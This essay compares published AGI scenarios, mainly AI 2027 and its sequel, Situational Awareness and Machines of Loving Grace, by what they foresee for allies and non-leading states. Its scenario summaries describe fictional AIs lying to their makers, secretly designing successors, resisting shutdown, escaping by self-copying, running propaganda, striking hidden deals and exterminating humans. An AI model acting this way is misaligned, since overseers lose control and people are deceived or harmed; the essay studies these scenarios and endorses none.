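# How published AGI scenarios depict the fate of allies and non-leading states

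## What are AGI scenarios, and how can their treatment of other countries be compared?

An AGI scenario is a written account of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what would follow for the world. Since 2023, forecasters, AI company leaders and policy institutes have published many of them, including month-by-month narratives of the near future, essays, plans and formal models. Nearly all focus on the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build the most capable AI systems. They tend to give only a few lines to other countries, where nearly four in five people live.

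Claims about allies in AGI scenarios are hard to compare because authors can describe the same arrangement differently. One may promise allies prosperity because he is considering their income, while another predicts dependence because he is considering their power. A fair comparison needs shared terms, an understanding of what kind of text each scenario is, and a fixed set of questions.

### The vocabulary

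AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses a common one, systems that can automate most of the tasks people now perform. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has used the term more narrowly. In the podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), he was willing to apply it to a system that automates all of AI research and perhaps little else. Such a system would transform a laboratory in California well before it could run a hospital in Jakarta. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

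An intelligence explosion is the hypothetical bridge from one to the other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. As AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, each new generation acts as a larger and faster research staff and builds the next one sooner. But research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these effects as *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation,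 and a year's progress at today's speed would take about five weeks. Those are big assumptions, because shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and slow training runs could each break the loop. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the idea to science and technology in general, with decades of progress happening in years or months.

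The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a more exact test, which is whether the holder has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. Some advantages fall short of that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, from weapons that confer a sweeping advantage but leave the deterrent working. The distinction matters a great deal for countries such as France and India, which have nuclear weapons but no leading AI company.

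Automating AI research could help turn a lead of months into a permanent one. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese rival and both improve at the same speed. The American company then automates its research and starts to move ten times faster. In the six months before the rival can do the same, the American company makes five years' worth of progress at the old speed. The rival is still only six months behind by the calendar, but the gap between the two sides' systems is now ten times as wide. The leader would still have to use those six months to make its lead permanent. Amadori and colleagues write that believers in this outcome expect the leader to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force.

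The example overstates the leader's advantage because it assumes that the full speed-up happens at once. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace of progress could take up to a year and a half to rise tenfold, so a six-month lead would probably amount to much less than five years of progress. If capabilities improve only gradually, a possibility *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) allows for, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. Authors disagree about whether anyone could reach a decisive advantage.

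### Four kinds of text

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story that its authors offer as plausible or likely. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Critics have called it science fiction. Kokotajlo replied, in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen.

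Vague expectations about the future are often inconsistent, and writing out a detailed scenario exposes this. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo recalled people who expected superintelligence to be a long way off until they wrote down the advances they foresaw for the next few years and realised that the remaining progress could not take so long.

A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. If it has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. Yet readers tend to find a story more believable as the author adds detail. Kokotajlo says that the real future will probably differ from *AI 2027* in many ways, and that he and his co-authors chose the path that seemed most likely to them out of many. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median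 estimates, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. The dates keep moving. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, whose title states that the intelligence explosion looks set for 2027 "after all".

A strategy essay argues for what a government or company should do, and describes the future its author expects if the advice is or is not followed. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), uses the word "manifesto" for two famous examples, *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Such essays are good evidence of what influential people want and think feasible, but poor evidence of what will happen. An essayist's statement that allies will share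 in the benefits is closer to an offer than a forecast, and the essayist often lacks the power to fulfil it.

The AI Futures Project's second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", according to its announcement. It still looks like a forecast, and the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a year-by-year timeline running to 2040. The project considers the plan plausible enough to aim for, which is a much weaker claim than calling it likely. A good outcome for some third country in *AI 2040* therefore doesn't contradict a bad one in *AI 2027*, and averaging the two would be a mistake.

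A set of alternative futures lets readers compare several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, developed its set through desk research and expert consultation, using methods from earlier scenario work by the RAND Corporation and Shell. Comparison is useful because, if one assumption changes between two scenarios and a country's fate changes with it, readers learn what the authors think that fate depends on. But a set of four scenarios does not imply that each has a one-in-four chance, and the real future may lie outside all of them. Some sets are also part of an argument for a policy. Anthropic, for example, contrasts two pictures of 2028 in a post about what America must do to stay ahead.

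Models and games start from rules. In a model, the authors state what each side wants and can do, then work out what follows. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* does this for superpowers and middle powers on the premise that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines who prevails. Relying on a single premise makes the reasoning easy to check, but a reader who rejects that premise has little reason to accept the result. In a game, people take the roles of governments and companies and make the choices. They may do things that no single author would have thought of, but one session records only what one group of players did on one occasion.

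The main texts, in order of date:

- February 2023: *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Koichi Takahashi; alternative futures
- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner; strategy essay
- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei; strategy essay
- January 2025: *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman; strategy essay
- March 2025: *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang; strategy essay
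- April 2025: *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues; scenario forecast
- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Machine Intelligence Research Institute; strategy essay
- November 2025: *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Alex Amadori and colleagues; model
- 2025: *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, Centre for Future Generations; alternative futures
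- February 2026: Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026); strategy essay
- June 2026: Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), *The Compute Coalition*; strategy essay
- July 2026: *AI 2040: Plan A*, AI Futures Project; strategy essay in the form of a scenario
- 2026: Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028; alternative futures
- 2026: *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment (2026); alternative futures

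Eight of these fourteen scenarios are strategy essays, and only *AI 2027* is strictly a forecast. Much of this literature's depiction of other countries therefore applies only if someone follows the advice in the essays.

### Who the other states are

A non-leading state is any country other than the United States and China. Writers on AI policy usually narrow this to "middle powers", a term with no agreed definition. An October 2026 Hindustan Times analysis, *How to survive a predatory world order*, begins with countries that have some means to influence world events, whether through size, wealth, technology, diplomacy or arms, and finds that perhaps ten or fifteen G20 members easily fit this description. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* applies the term to advanced economies that are leaving their AI strategy open, and lists Japan, India, Canada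 and much of Europe.

The definition of a middle power determines which countries are included. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) objects that a test of economic advancement excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in its sample. It instead counts jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) but have some leverage through their market, regional influence or regulatory activity. France and Canada are borderline cases even under this definition, because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though below the paper's threshold for the frontier. A workable compromise is to count any non-leading state with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence events as a middle power, and to accept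 that some cases will be unclear.

When reading scenarios, what a state has to bargain with matters more than its rank. Treaty allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have an American promise of defence. Supply-chain states have a chokepoint, a step in production that others cannot quickly replace. The semiconductor industry, for example, could not run without firms in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Nuclear-armed states, Russia above all, can threaten terrible damage however far they fall behind in AI, unless someone finds a way to neutralise their weapons. Poorer countries mostly have none of these assets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that middle powers, unlike the least developed countries, have working economies and bureaucracies and so "have something to transform".

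The groups overlap. Britain is a treaty ally that also has nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands is a treaty ally that also has a chokepoint. Taiwan has a chokepoint but no defence treaty with the United States. The Gulf monarchies, which have money and energy for data centres, don't fit neatly into any group.

### Four questions

The first question about any text is whether the country is safe. Safety means freedom from conquest and coercion by other states, and from harm by AI systems that no one controls. If humans lose control of AI altogether, no country is safe, even one allied with Washington.

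Scenarios can also be compared by whether a country can use the best AI systems. A government may get the newest model immediately, get a weaker version, or get access on terms that a foreign official can cancel. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes a real case from June 2026, when an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

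Scenarios can be compared by whether a country shares in the gains from AGI, since a country can use the technology without earning much from it. Its firms might work much faster with a foreign model but pay most of the extra profit to the model's owner. Schwab and colleagues note that governments of non-leading states have to deal with models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. A country would count as sharing in the gains if a leading state transferred money, technology or computing power to it, or if it earned rents from hosting data centres.

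The last question is whether the country has a say in what the leading state and its companies build, how fast they build it, and who may use it. Being told of a decision afterwards does not count as having a say, but control of a chokepoint can, if the government is able to use it without ruining its own economy.

Many authors answer only one or two of these questions. Skipping a question is a fair sign that an author gave the country little thought, but it doesn't mean the answer is "no".

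The answers can also differ for a single country. Verania, an invented country, has a defence treaty with the United States and cheap hydroelectric power. American troops guard its border, its companies get each new American model on the same day as American companies, and rent from American data centres pays for generous pensions. Then the leading American laboratory asks Washington for permission to let its AI design its own successor. Washington consults Beijing and agrees, and Verania's prime minister learns of it from the newspaper. Verania is safe, well supplied and prosperous, but it had no part in this major decision.

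Because of that one "no", the other answers could change for the worse. Chatham House, writing about real countries that align themselves with a superpower, warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities shift. If a later president wanted the data centres back on American soil, Verania could not stop the move, and would lose its rent and perhaps its access as well.

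## What happens to other countries in AI 2027 and similar narratives?

America's allies do worse in *AI 2027* than the fictional Verania did. They get American AI late and in limited form, and they learn what the leading laboratory has built from a memo leaked to the New York Times. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, almost everyone dies in 2030. In the other, most people become much better off, and their countries join a world government that the United States controls. Other governments have almost no influence on which ending happens.

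AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain builds models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and each does more of the research that produces the next. Other countries appear in little more than a dozen passages, most of them a sentence or two long.

### Up to October 2027

AI 2027 mentions Taiwan earlier and more often than any other country outside the two leading powers. In mid-2026 China holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, partly from smuggled Taiwanese chips, and Communist Party officials discuss blockading or invading the island. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), and both powers move forces around Taiwan. By August, hawks in Beijing are urging action because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still supplies more than 80 per cent of American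 AI chips. Neither ending includes an invasion. No Taiwanese official makes any decisions, although the island has the most valuable chokepoint in the story.

An appendix to AI 2027 describes a Russian attempt to steal Agent-2 at about the same time as the Chinese one. It fails because Russia waited too long and put too little effort into infiltrating the right places. Russian spies regularly steal research secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AGI project that could use them. This suggests that espionage does little to help weaker states catch up, since only a country with the necessary chips and researchers can use what it steals.

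AI 2027 first mentions allies in May 2027, when they are "out of the loop". OpenBrain has had Agent-3, which outperforms the best human programmers, since March. It has promised to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as release to outside customers. OpenBrain is using Agent-3 only internally, to speed up research, so it does not yet have to share it. According to a note, the European Union is similarly behind because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. Allies may also lose an informal source of information that month, when some non-American employees are forced out of the company by new security clearance requirements.

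The British case is the scenario's most specific account of an ally, and the mechanism is plausible. Neither side breaks a promise, but they wrote their agreement on the assumption that a model matters once customers can buy it. The most important use of AI then becomes internal to the developer, where customers don't see it.

In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, to the public. AI 2027 mentions no restriction on foreign buyers, so companies in other countries could presumably use it. In August the White House expands what it shares with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It gives them useful information and limited access to some isolated copies of Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a geopolitical conflict.

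By then Agent-3 is five months old, and Agent-4 arrives the following month. Delay is a serious disadvantage because OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is accelerating, from about a year's worth at the old pace every month in June to a year's worth every week by September. Japan, South Korea, Germany and France are not in the Five Eyes, and nothing in the text suggests that they get even this much.

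In AI 2027, a memo leaked in October gives evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and is working against them. Allied governments are outraged to learn that Washington has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

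These summits are the only joint action by other states in *AI 2027*, and nothing comes of them. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and American officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4. Those who want to stop cite the evidence against it, while those who want to continue reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. Nobody in the room mentions Europe or India. The committee votes six to four to continue in one ending and six to four to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides changes the outcome for every country.

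One could defend this as realistic. The committee decides within weeks, which is too fast for a summit to produce more than a communiqué, and the attending governments have few quick ways to hurt the United States. But it is also a narrative choice. The vote is so close that a credible threat from a country that supplies essential equipment might well have moved two members, and AI 2027 doesn't explore what would happen if a country made such a threat.

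### How much compute is left for everyone else

In AI 2027, American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in August 2027, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and China holds 10 per cent. That leaves 20 per cent for the rest of the world, which is as much as OpenBrain has and twice China's share, but the scenario never discusses it.

Other countries could not use all their compute in a single project. According to *AI 2027*, the United States has 70 per cent of the world's compute but could readily pool only 50 percentage points of that, because the rest sits in small clusters or runs critical services. If the same proportion held elsewhere, other countries could pool about 14 per cent of the world's compute. By comparison, DeepCent uses about three-quarters of China's chips, or about 7.5 per cent of the world's compute, by the scenario's figures.

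A shortage of chips therefore can't fully explain why China matters in this story and other countries don't. China has one government that can force its companies to merge their research, and it has a stolen copy of Agent-2 to start from. The other 20 per cent belongs to dozens of countries, some of them enemies, with no joint project and no comparable model. My 14 per cent is therefore generous, because it assumes that Russia, India, Pakistan and the members of the European Union would all pool their chips.

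### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the American government's trust by being extremely useful. In November 2027 China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the President refuses because America is winning. In 2028 both countries open special economic zones, areas where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Factories there build robots, weapons and more factories. The rest of the world watches the arms buildup "in horror".

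In 2029 America and China make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both countries to flourish, and the scenario adds "along with everyone else" in brackets. The agreement is a sham, because both countries' AIs are misaligned and have designed Consensus-1 to serve themselves.

Later that year the existing zones fill up and new ones open all over the world. Other governments agree readily because early investors in the zones have become trillionaires. Life is very good for a few months, with poverty ended, cures for most diseases, and a luxurious basic income for people whose work no longer matters. By early 2030 the robot economy needs the land that humans still occupy, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into it because it has captured governments and the media. In the middle of the year it releases biological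 weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

In the race ending of AI 2027, no country is safe, including US allies. Other countries get access to the best AI, or something close to it, when OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, and they share in the gains for a year or two. But the system providing both the access and the gains is preparing to kill their people. No government has any say after granting Consensus-1 its permits.

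### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, outside researchers help OpenBrain prove that Agent-4 has been lying. The company shuts it down and builds a new series of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4, whose reasoning humans can read at first. To protect the company's lead, the President uses emergency powers to sell most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

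In December 2027 American and Chinese diplomats consider several ways to end the race. Two of them, a single international research project and an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, might have given other countries a formal role. The two governments choose neither, because each is afraid of seeming to give in and neither trusts the technology for verifying the other's compliance. Washington instead tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry devices that report their location and can restrict their use. A third country that buys such chips would presumably have American controls inside its own datacentres.

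AI 2027 gives its fullest account of other countries in three sentences set in February 2028. Russia, far behind in AI, expresses resentment and hints at "strategic countermeasures". Some European leaders call for an independent AI effort, but Europe's capabilities remain insufficient. Countries in the Middle East, Africa and South America watch uneasily and recognise "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". None of these reactions affects later events. Russia never takes its countermeasures, which is odd for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads whose deterrent might soon stop working.

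Two AIs negotiate the settlement in July. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is misaligned and secretly offers to betray its government. Safer-4, which is loyal to its American controllers, bargains with it over the resources of outer space. Safer-4 gets most of them and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about what happens on Earth, and would let Safer-4 turn China into an American puppet state in exchange for a few per cent more of space. The two AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public, which promises peace between America and China. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, will enforce both agreements.

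Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while Beijing hears only about the decoy. No other government takes part or learns the truth, although the bargain allocates resources that might belong to all of humanity. Safer-4 describes its long-term goal as a universe of utopian colonies populated by "Americans and their allies". That might reassure allies, but it leaves unclear who counts as one, which would matter to people in countries such as Brazil or Nigeria.

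In 2029 poverty disappears even in developing countries, "thanks to UBI and foreign aid" (universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone). In 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government's own AI systems sabotage its crackdown, and the protests grow into a bloodless coup supported by drones, followed by elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences have planned the coup for years. Similar events occur in other, unnamed countries. International conflicts fade or end in America's favour, and countries join a highly federalised world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control".

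Other countries are therefore safe from extinction and from a war between the great powers, but not from interference. The scenario doesn't name the countries where coups take place, so readers can't tell whether only dictatorships are at risk. In May 2028 the public gets only a smaller version of Safer-4, with hidden instructions to improve public opinion of AI, while the Americans who control the full version keep it to themselves. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think most people would end up far better off than they expected to be in 2025, but poor countries receive their share of the gains as aid, which donors can stop. The answer to the fourth question depends on who controls the world government.

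According to an appendix to *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee controls the AIs through 2028. By then it has between five and ten technology executives and between five and ten American officials, including the President. The appendix says this arrangement can't last. Either the committee gives up its power, first to Congress and perhaps eventually to the public, or it seizes power permanently. The appendix describes both outcomes as plausible and predicts that the struggle will be over by 2030, even if outsiders can't yet tell who won.

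Foreigners have no part in this struggle. According to the appendix, they have some hope because a larger group in control is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. But other countries would still depend on the kindness of American politicians and voters. The committee's members had already asked in March 2028 whether the AI should balance the interests of all humans or only those of Americans, but they mostly avoided answering.

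The word "federalised" could soften this conclusion, because members of a federation keep many powers. A country might run its own schools, courts and taxes much as before while Washington decides on weapons and AI, though the text gives no details. Even then, other countries would have no say in the decisions that matter most in this story.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote this ending by starting from a bad situation and looking for the most likely way in which humans could stay in control. They state that they do not endorse many of the choices made along the way, and in notes to *AI 2027* they say they hope the events it depicts do not happen. Their recommendation is the later *AI 2040: Plan A*. They also warn that their forecast is much better grounded up to 2026 than after it, and nearly everything about allies happens after 2026. The passages on other countries are best read as guesses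 about how a race between two powers would affect them.

### When several AIs compete

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) gives other countries a much larger role. It keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down. Its main author wrote it during a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were closely involved in choosing what happens.

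The second change involves other countries. In the original scenario, American intelligence officials worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. A note compares this to Hernán Cortés, who fled the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and came back to destroy it. In the 2026 story, that fear comes true. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and later copies itself to computers around the world. In November 2027 it publishes its own weights, so that any government with enough compute can run it, and contacts leaders in several dozen countries.

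In a shrewd pitch to other governments, the AI claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that Washington plans a world in which all other countries are client states or cease to exist. It admits that they have reason to distrust it, but argues that they should trust America less. It says they can monitor what it does and shut it down at any time. It also tells some leaders that it could help them personally.

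Agent-4 is offering a model near the frontier, which the owners of that spare 20 per cent of compute lacked in the original scenario. Washington responds to this competition by setting aside 15 per cent of America's AI compute as a Sovereign Compute Fund for countries that accept its terms. If America still had 70 per cent of world compute, the fund would come to about 10 per cent of the world total, as much as all of China has in *AI 2027*. Members may also use and adapt the most powerful version of Elara-3, the leading American model, though America doesn't guarantee them later ones. In return, American auditors may inspect members' large datacentres for traces of Agent-4. The United States also opens its own datacentres to foreign inspectors.

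Nine close allies receive seats with limited votes on the Oversight Committee: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. Americans make most day-to-day decisions alone, but allies may vote on certain high-stakes ones, including anything that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The United States also threatens any country that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. All nine allies quickly accept. More than a dozen countries, among them Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and start to use Agent-4, at first cautiously and for minor tasks.

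In the original scenario, the Five Eyes get limited access to one ageing model as a goodwill gesture. In this one, many more countries get the best American model, and nine get votes, because they could otherwise go to another supplier. The most useful lesson a middle power could take from the two stories is that countries are treated better when they can threaten to switch suppliers, though the AI Futures Project does not draw this lesson itself.

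But the rival supplier, Agent-4, harms the countries that host it. It encourages crime there so that their governments will ask it for help. As tension with America grows, many of them let it choose targets for drones and missiles, and it secretly breaks into the military software of others. On 4 December 2027, an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's datacentre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China threaten nuclear war if the United States doesn't stop developing AI. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. The Emirates' only role is to host the datacentre, and the scenario doesn't mention them again.

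Other states in this story choose between suppliers, inspect datacentres and start a military crisis, but it is debatable how far these decisions are their own. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner Deep-2 have flooded the internet with anti-American propaganda, and Elara-3 advises Washington that the two AIs are covertly directing much of what happens. The countries that align with America choose more freely, but only among options that Washington sets.

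Their influence doesn't last. Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer Elara-3 a deal under which they leave Earth alone and take three-quarters of the universe, while Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House agrees. The public sees only an arms-control treaty, signed by the United States, China and a handful of other countries with enough compute to upset it. At first the treaty requires them to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, at great economic cost. By the end of 2028 a new AI, Consensus-1, runs on most AI chips and enforces both the treaty and the secret deal.

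Only the highest levels of the American government know about the bargain, which gives away most of the universe. Nobody tells the nine allies, although they had just won votes on the most important decisions, and the story doesn't mention their seats again. The treaty also ends the competition that had made America generous, since every major power now depends on the same AI for enforcement. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States.

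As in the slowdown ending, people survive but many governments do not, though the scare along the way is worse. Access is better for a while, at least for countries that accept inspection. Everyone receives a basic income from 2029, although humanity's share of space goes to America and its allies. As far as the text shows, nine countries have a limited say for a few weeks and the rest have none.

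The main author was surprised to end up so close to the original. He tried a version in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems that he doesn't describe. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something real about the world or his lack of imagination, and he admits he borrowed the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Two stories from the same small group, with a shared plot device, are weak evidence that such a race would lead to a world government under American control.

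In comments published with the story, Kokotajlo wrote that so much geopolitical upheaval in a few months, followed by a grand treaty, seemed "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He wrote that America might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. He still takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises that the AI Futures Project runs. That suggests that when people play out such a crisis, countries other than America and China don't always stay as quiet as they do in *AI 2027*.

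## What do plans for a US-led coalition promise allies?

In the AI Futures Project's second story, nine allies get votes and access to computing power, but only once America fears losing them to a rival supplier. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei want the United States to bring its allies in from the start, because they think it needs their help to beat China. If either plan worked, allies would be fairly safe. But neither plan promises them money or settles whether they could use the best models. Aschenbrenner hints that allies might get a veto over how America uses superintelligence, but would put the datacentres in the United States. Amodei would let members trade chips freely, but gives them no vote on what American companies build.

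### Aschenbrenner's inner and outer groups

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The companies could stay private, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do while working for the Pentagon.

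He calls this project inevitable, but he describes its coalition of foreign partners as a "free variable" that people could still get right or wrong. He proposes two groups.

The inner group would develop superintelligence together. Aschenbrenner wants Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democracies for their industry. The group would have more money and talent than America alone and control the whole supply chain. Its members would coordinate on safety and military problems, and provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence. Most of these advantages go to the project. The checks are the clearest gain for allies, but he doesn't describe how they would work.

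Aschenbrenner is more definite about where the machines would go. He says the project should use "every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train AI) and that the new clusters, which would cost trillions of dollars, should all be in the United States. Allied chips and scientists would therefore serve American datacentres, and the rent that paid Verania's pensions would stay in America. The Gulf monarchies would lose out too, because Aschenbrenner rejects clusters in "dictatorships that offer easy money" in another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "The Free World Must Prevail".

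Aschenbrenner doesn't name Taiwan as a member, although its factories make most of the chips the project would need. Taiwan appears in the essay mainly as a place where a war might start. He points out that his date for AGI and common estimates of when China will be ready to invade Taiwan both fall around 2027. He compares the situation to one in which most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960.

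The outer group could include non-democracies. Its members would receive "the peaceful benefits of superintelligence" and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, commit to deploying AI safely, and accept limits on applications with both civilian and military uses. Aschenbrenner models this arrangement on Atoms for Peace (President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology), the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

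Aschenbrenner would also make China an offer, but only once it was clear that America would win decisively, so that China had no better option. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept rules on safety and proliferation. These terms look at least as good as those for Brazil, which never took part in the race.

Aschenbrenner wants America to enforce non-proliferation on states that refuse the coalition's offer, using force if necessary, and names Russia, North Korea and Iran among those it must stop. He doesn't discuss a friendly country, such as France, that wants to keep an independent AI project.

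A promise not to attack matters a great deal in Aschenbrenner's scenario, because he thinks superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. It could find submarines, sabotage missiles with mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for each enemy warhead. He is writing about America's adversaries, but British and French submarines would be just as exposed. His example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000.

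Aschenbrenner's terms include a promise not to attack states in the outer group, but they wouldn't oblige America to help if a neighbour attacked one of them. Most of these states also lack the American defence treaties that NATO members, Japan and South Korea already have, and which Aschenbrenner presumably expects to continue.

He addresses model access most clearly in a footnote, where he expects developers to release models that are a couple of years out of date for anyone to use, spreading the benefits of AI widely. Such a model might greatly help a hospital in Nairobi, but it would be nearly useless for defence if, as he also argues, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War.

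### What Britain got from the Quebec Agreement

Aschenbrenner models the inner group on the secret agreement that Churchill and Roosevelt signed at Quebec in August 1943. They pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner summarises the other main terms as a promise not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. If an AI agreement copied the consent requirement, each member of the inner group could veto an attack that used superintelligence. Allies would then be in a much stronger position than the nine with limited votes in the AI Futures Project's story.

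It is hard to see how such a veto would work. The Quebec Agreement needed the consent of two governments, while NATO alone has 32 members. Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change every week during the intelligence explosion, and AI systems to act at 10 to 100 times human speed or more. It is also unclear what would count as use. Everyone knows when a country has dropped an atomic bomb, but a superintelligence would be running all the time, and its owner might use it to break into a foreign network or plan a blockade. Aschenbrenner says only that the inner group "might look like" the Quebec Agreement, so he may have meant a wartime partnership in general.

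Aschenbrenner leaves out the discouraging history of what happened to Britain afterwards. The agreement let the American president decide what share of the post-war commercial benefits Britain would get. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the agreement when Congress passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which stopped the US from sharing nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 and tested its own atomic bomb in 1952. It regained close cooperation with the US in 1958, after also testing a hydrogen bomb.

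Britain regained American nuclear cooperation by building the weapon itself. A country that had sent its best AI researchers and chips to America would find that much harder to do. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to be involved this time and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He doesn't propose a public, Senate-ratified treaty with the allies, though one would fix the weakness that undid the Quebec Agreement.

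### Amodei's coalition from 2024 to 2026

Amodei set out the first version of his plan, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Like Aschenbrenner, he compared its offer to Atoms for Peace. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, the coalition would win over more and more of the world and isolate its worst adversaries. Eventually those adversaries would be better off taking the same bargain as everyone else, giving up competition with the democracies in exchange for all the benefits. The article adds that the coalition could use its strength to secure democratic reforms.

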